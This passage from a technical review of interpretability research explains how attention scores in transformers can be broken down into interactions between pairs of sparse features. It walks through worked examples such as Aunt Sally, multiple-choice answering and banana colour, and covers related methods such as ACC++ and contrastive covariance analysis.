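A further gap, more important for configural computation, is that a list of weight pieces doesn't explain what happens at a neuron's threshold. In the logic network, one piece would compute a − b and pass it to neuron e, but the threshold inside e turns this difference into a test for "a and not b". Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet explained these nonlinear interactions, although a preliminary analysis suggests that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case.

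Larger models are another obstacle. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each weight piece to a sparse activation feature that determines when the piece is active. They train the pieces to reproduce the output of one matrix at a time, and have applied the method to models as large as Qwen-3-8B. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a language model judging these pieces picked out an unrelated example 62% of the time. It did so 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

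Cao and colleagues also tested their method on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Without using labels from earlier work on the circuit, they recovered pieces that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other name to the output. The IOI circuit is a more realistic benchmark than the logic network but a less certain one, because researchers inferred it from experiments. The method drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because this requirement had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Since the method works on one matrix at a time, a piece cannot skip a layer, but without the requirement a sparse activation feature could still memorise a frequent input, as Olah's transcoder did.

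## Attention as an interaction between pairs of features

Only attention carries information between positions in a transformer, so a model has to use it to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

An attention layer contains several heads. At each position, every head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the activation. The dot product of the query at one position and the key at another gives a score. For each query, the softmax function turns the scores of all available positions into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies information from, and values determine what it copies.

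### What frozen attention leaves out

The first attribution graphs showed what information attention copied from earlier words, but not why the model attended to those words. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the output "Sally", but it does not show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

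The omission comes from holding the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.9 when the last word is "Aunt" and 0.1 when it is "Doctor". Suppose also that copying "Sally" with a weight of 1 would raise its logit by 10.

| | Real head | Frozen head |
|---|---|---|
| **"Sally" earlier, "Aunt" last** | 9 | 9 |
| **"Sally" earlier, "Doctor" last** | 1 | 9 |
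| **Another name earlier, "Aunt" last** | 0 | 0 |
| **Another name earlier, "Doctor" last** | 0 | 0 |

The interaction contrast between the earlier name and the last word is 9 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 8 for the real head and zero for the frozen head. Freezing makes the graph's edges add up exactly, but it does so by removing this interaction.

Researchers still use this simplification. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the input under study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called explaining why models attend where they do "the core remaining problem" in the study of attention.

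### A score as a sum over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a remedy that relies on the form of the score. Let x be the activation at the query position and y the activation at the key position. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the score is

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W y, where W = W_Qᵀ W_K

An SAE writes each activation as a sum of features, a bias and a reconstruction error:

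x = Σ aᵢ fᵢ + b + e

y = Σ a′ⱼ fⱼ + b + e′

Multiplying these out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ a′ⱼ (fᵢᵀ W fⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

In a given head, each pair of features has a fixed weight, fᵢᵀ W fⱼ. Kamath and colleagues call the breakdown of an attention score into feature pairs a query-key (QK) attribution and list its terms by size.

One of their prompts changes the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku continues with "Sue". The features in the next table come from that case, but the numbers are invented. Each feature's activation is in brackets.

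| Query features on the last "Mary" | Key feature "token after 'Mary'" (1.5) | Key feature "name of aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **"Mary" (2)** | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| **"Name of aunt or uncle" (1)** | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

The four products add up to 4.4. If the bias and error terms add a constant 0.6, the score for "Sue" is 5. Removing the "Mary" feature from the query side lowers the score to 1.6, removing "token after 'Mary'" from the key side lowers it to 2, and removing both lowers it to 1.6. The interaction contrast is 5 − 1.6 − 2 + 1.6 = 3, which is the product for that pair. The contrast equals the product for any pair of query and key features, because everything else in the score cancels.

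Two features on the same side, by contrast, contribute to the score only additively. The score can therefore represent a match between two positions, but a combination of features at one position needs its own conjunction feature unless the softmax makes those features interact.

In the real prompt, Kamath and colleagues also found strong products for the two matching pairs ("Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and an aunt's name with an aunt's name) and weak products for the crossed pairs. They conclude that the matrix of products has a rank of at least 2. If the matrix had rank 1, the head would reduce each position to one number and multiply the two numbers, so it could not produce strong products for both matching pairs and weak products for both crossed pairs.

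Features are usually described by the texts that activate them, which can miss their role in these products. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead pass each feature's direction through the query and key weights of the next layer. This shows how the feature changes what its own position attends to, and how strongly later positions attend to that position. They find that features take part in attention most in the middle layers. Their calculation normalises each feature separately, whereas the model normalises the whole activation, so the results are approximate.

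### Why the model attends to "Sally"

To apply the method to "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues first had to find the heads that carried the edge. They calculated each head's share of the edge, which they call its head loading, from its attention weight and how well the copied feature matched the later feature.

The explanation has two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the preceding word, "Aunt", mainly because a "first name" feature on the query side interacts with a "title preceding name" feature on the key side. These heads copy information from "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", which adds a feature there for "name of an aunt or uncle". At the second "Aunt", where the text ends, other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular, and they copy "Sally" forward as the prediction.

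Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by changing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only where the heads computed their keys. The values stayed the same, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. When the researchers removed the feature from the keys, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the feature guides attention, although the experiment changed only the key side of the pair.

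They had to edit between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many edits were enough. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit.

### Choosing an answer

Attention matters even more in multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The older graph connected the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer but did not show how the model chose among the three.

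The QK attributions show that the relevant heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Part of the attention score comes from the product of this feature and the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. This tendency is stronger when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, because the product of the "correct answer" feature and a query feature for that situation adds to the score.

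As a test, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature on the text of answer B. In two further versions, they also added it to the text of A or C. They report that steering the feature changed the model's choice and that the experiments validated the mechanism.

How Haiku computes the "correct answer" feature is less clear. It seems to combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other positions. The dictionary has a feature for the result of this relation between question and answer, but the step that produced it is still mostly unexplained.

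### Is a banana yellow or red?

Another experiment comes closer to isolating a relation. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

Two sets of heads check the pair directly. In "concordance heads", the product of "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side raises the score, and the product of "red" and "banana" lowers it. In "discordance heads", the signs are reversed. Similar noun features on "banana" feed both answers, so the two graphs differ mainly in which heads carry the information, and a graph that adds all the heads together would hide this difference.

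When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

These prompts still cover only half of a two-by-two table. The other half would use a second object, such as a strawberry, for which "red" is right and "yellow" is wrong. If the heads detect whether the colour matches the object, changing the colour should have the opposite effect for the second object.

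### Limits of the method

QK attributions explain attention scores, but the weight on each position also depends on the scores at other positions. Suppose "Sue" has a score of 5 and the only other position has a score of 3. The softmax then gives "Sue" 88% of the attention. If removing the "Mary" feature lowers the score of "Sue" to 1.6 and leaves the other score unchanged, the share for "Sue" falls to 20%. If the removal lowers both scores by 3.4, the share stays at 88%. A large product can therefore leave the weights unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can list the products at every position, but they have to look for important competing positions by hand.

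*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) includes the competition in its calculation. Its method, ACC++, splits an attention head's input into contributions from earlier components along the directions that the head reads. It then removes the most influential contributions one by one until the attention weight itself falls below a threshold. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit had 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method that used a linear approximation.

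ACC++ does not need an SAE, but its pieces are harder to describe. For 63% of pieces in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma, a language model given the piece's description could recognise examples of it better than chance. In GPT-2, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the two names, which shows that the model can use different mechanisms when the same words are arranged differently.

Positional information is another gap. If a text mentions several aunts, the model may need to attend to the most recent one, and Kamath and colleagues left open how it does so. Many models also use rotary position encodings, which make the attention score depend on positional information that is missing from the features. ACC++ handles this by applying the rotation to the activations before splitting them up.

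The number of possible routes through the attention heads is also a problem. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that crosses five layers can go through one of the heads or bypass them all at each layer, which makes 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Edges through the MLPs are linear with transcoders but not with this method, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt under study.

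Several heads in one layer can also share a task. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse features that copy information between positions. When they tied each feature to a single head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the problem by training GPT-2 further to use less attention. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model. However, the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

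Open models now have a related tool. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs use a sparse replacement for the attention layers to show which pairs of features contribute most to each attention score.

### Finding the part of a score that records a match

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for relations in queries and keys without a dictionary. They choose a property and collect pairs in which the query and the key match on it and pairs in which they don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. For each pair they multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a table qkᵀ. They then subtract the average table for mismatches from the average table for matches:

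ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matches − average of qkᵀ over mismatches

If the property has two values and all four combinations are equally common, ΔC is half the interaction contrast of qkᵀ. Anything that depends on the query alone or the key alone cancels. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions in the queries and keys that carry the match, and the rank of ΔC is the number of these directions.

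Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads trained to find the item that matched a query on two known properties. The method recovered the right number of directions for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. With fewer dimensions, the properties shared directions and the method no longer separated them.

They then studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B bind objects to boxes. A prompt might list nine objects and their boxes, starting with the hat in box O and the jam in box Z, and then ask which box contains the jam. Earlier researchers had found that models can answer by using the order of the pairs, matching the second object to the second box, or by using the object's identity. In the heads that most often attended to the right box, the match in order usually took up two or three dimensions, and the match in identity took up nine or ten.

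To test these directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the corresponding parts of the keys between two boxes. Swapping either the order part or the identity part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect. The order directions came from prompts about a single object but also worked for other objects, so they encode more than a link between one word and one box.

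ΔC could in principle also detect matching tags of the kind that Feng and Steinhardt found signs of, which an SAE may miss.

The same method was less informative for categories such as fruits and animals, where ΔC had rank 1 for each category. If all the queries in one calculation are for fruit, they differ little from one another, so subtracting the averages gives roughly the typical query times the difference between fruit keys and other keys. This product has rank 1 regardless of what the head does. Swapping these directions still moved some, but not all, of the attention between categories.

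Unlike a dictionary, the method finds only relations that researchers already know to look for. It also left part of the scores in the box task unexplained.

### Heads outside the test prompt

A head may do something different in ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows a head's attention across many texts, together with its QK attributions, and used it to study Haiku again.

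None of the texts that most strongly activated the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. When the model is about to repeat something from the context, the head seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant. The label "correct answer" describes only one use of the head. Different features are active in each use, but the head's key weights map many features for relevant content close together, even though these features are nearly perpendicular in the activations. Luger and colleagues have not surveyed the head systematically, and they are not certain that it has only one function.

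Another head responds to a mismatch. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say all of them are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city, compared with 20% expected by chance.

They also compared queries for countries with keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key. For a query q and a key k with averages q̄ and k̄, the dot product becomes

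(q − q̄) · (k − k̄) = q·k − q·k̄ − q̄·k + q̄·k̄

This has the form of an interaction contrast because it removes whatever a country or a city contributes on its own. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 for cities in the country and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the model's activations, before the head's weights apply, the similarity between a country and its cities was 0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

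The pattern is less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. In the QK attributions, this weight came from an interaction between an "Ivory Coast" feature and Zambian features that an earlier head had copied to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. The median weight with 51 other African countries was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries is only part of the explanation.

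A third head shows that a few attributions can be weak evidence for a general rule. It links the two parts into which the model splits a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs of features suggest that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999, but it attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Pairs of patches in vision transformers

Blocking attention between distant patches in DINOv2 made it worse at visual anagrams, so QK attributions might show which features those patches compare. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* breaks attention scores into terms and finds that products of content with position made up a larger share in DINOv2 than in the supervised ViT at every layer. This fits the idea that DINOv2 relates what is in one patch to where another patch lies, but the decomposition treats content as a single term, so it does not identify specific features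 such as an ear or a trunk. The other vision studies that Lee and colleagues review use singular value decomposition or trained probes.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 and linked the sparse features into circuits. To keep the circuits small, they left out the attention modules and averaged each feature over all patches, so the circuits cannot show how one patch relates to another. The circuits still reproduced most of the models' behaviour on ImageNet photographs, with scores between 82% and 94%. However, a model can score highly on these photographs while ignoring arrangement, as the BagNets showed.

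Their SAEs could still supply the features for a better test. Researchers could calculate QK attributions in the middle layers of DINOv2 for both images of an anagram pair. If the network recognises the animal by relating its parts, the products between patches should differ between the two arrangements, and removing the largest of these products should lower the Configural Shape Score.

### Relations without extra dictionary entries

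QK attributions avoid the main problem with conjunction features, which is that every pair needs its own entry. Describing a head that compares 1,000 objects with 100 colours takes 1,100 entries instead of 100,000, because the weights for the pairs come from the head's own query and key matrices. These weights cannot be arbitrary, since the rank of W is at most the number of dimensions in a query, often around 100. A head can therefore store relations that follow a pattern more easily than a long list of exceptions.

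The explanation also links a combination to its parts. In the banana example, the concordance heads write a "plausible property" feature that later layers can read. An SAE at a later layer would show only that feature, but the QK attributions trace it back to "banana" and "yellow". A sparse dictionary can therefore help describe a relational computation if the method also models pairs of features and the dictionary contains the features being compared.
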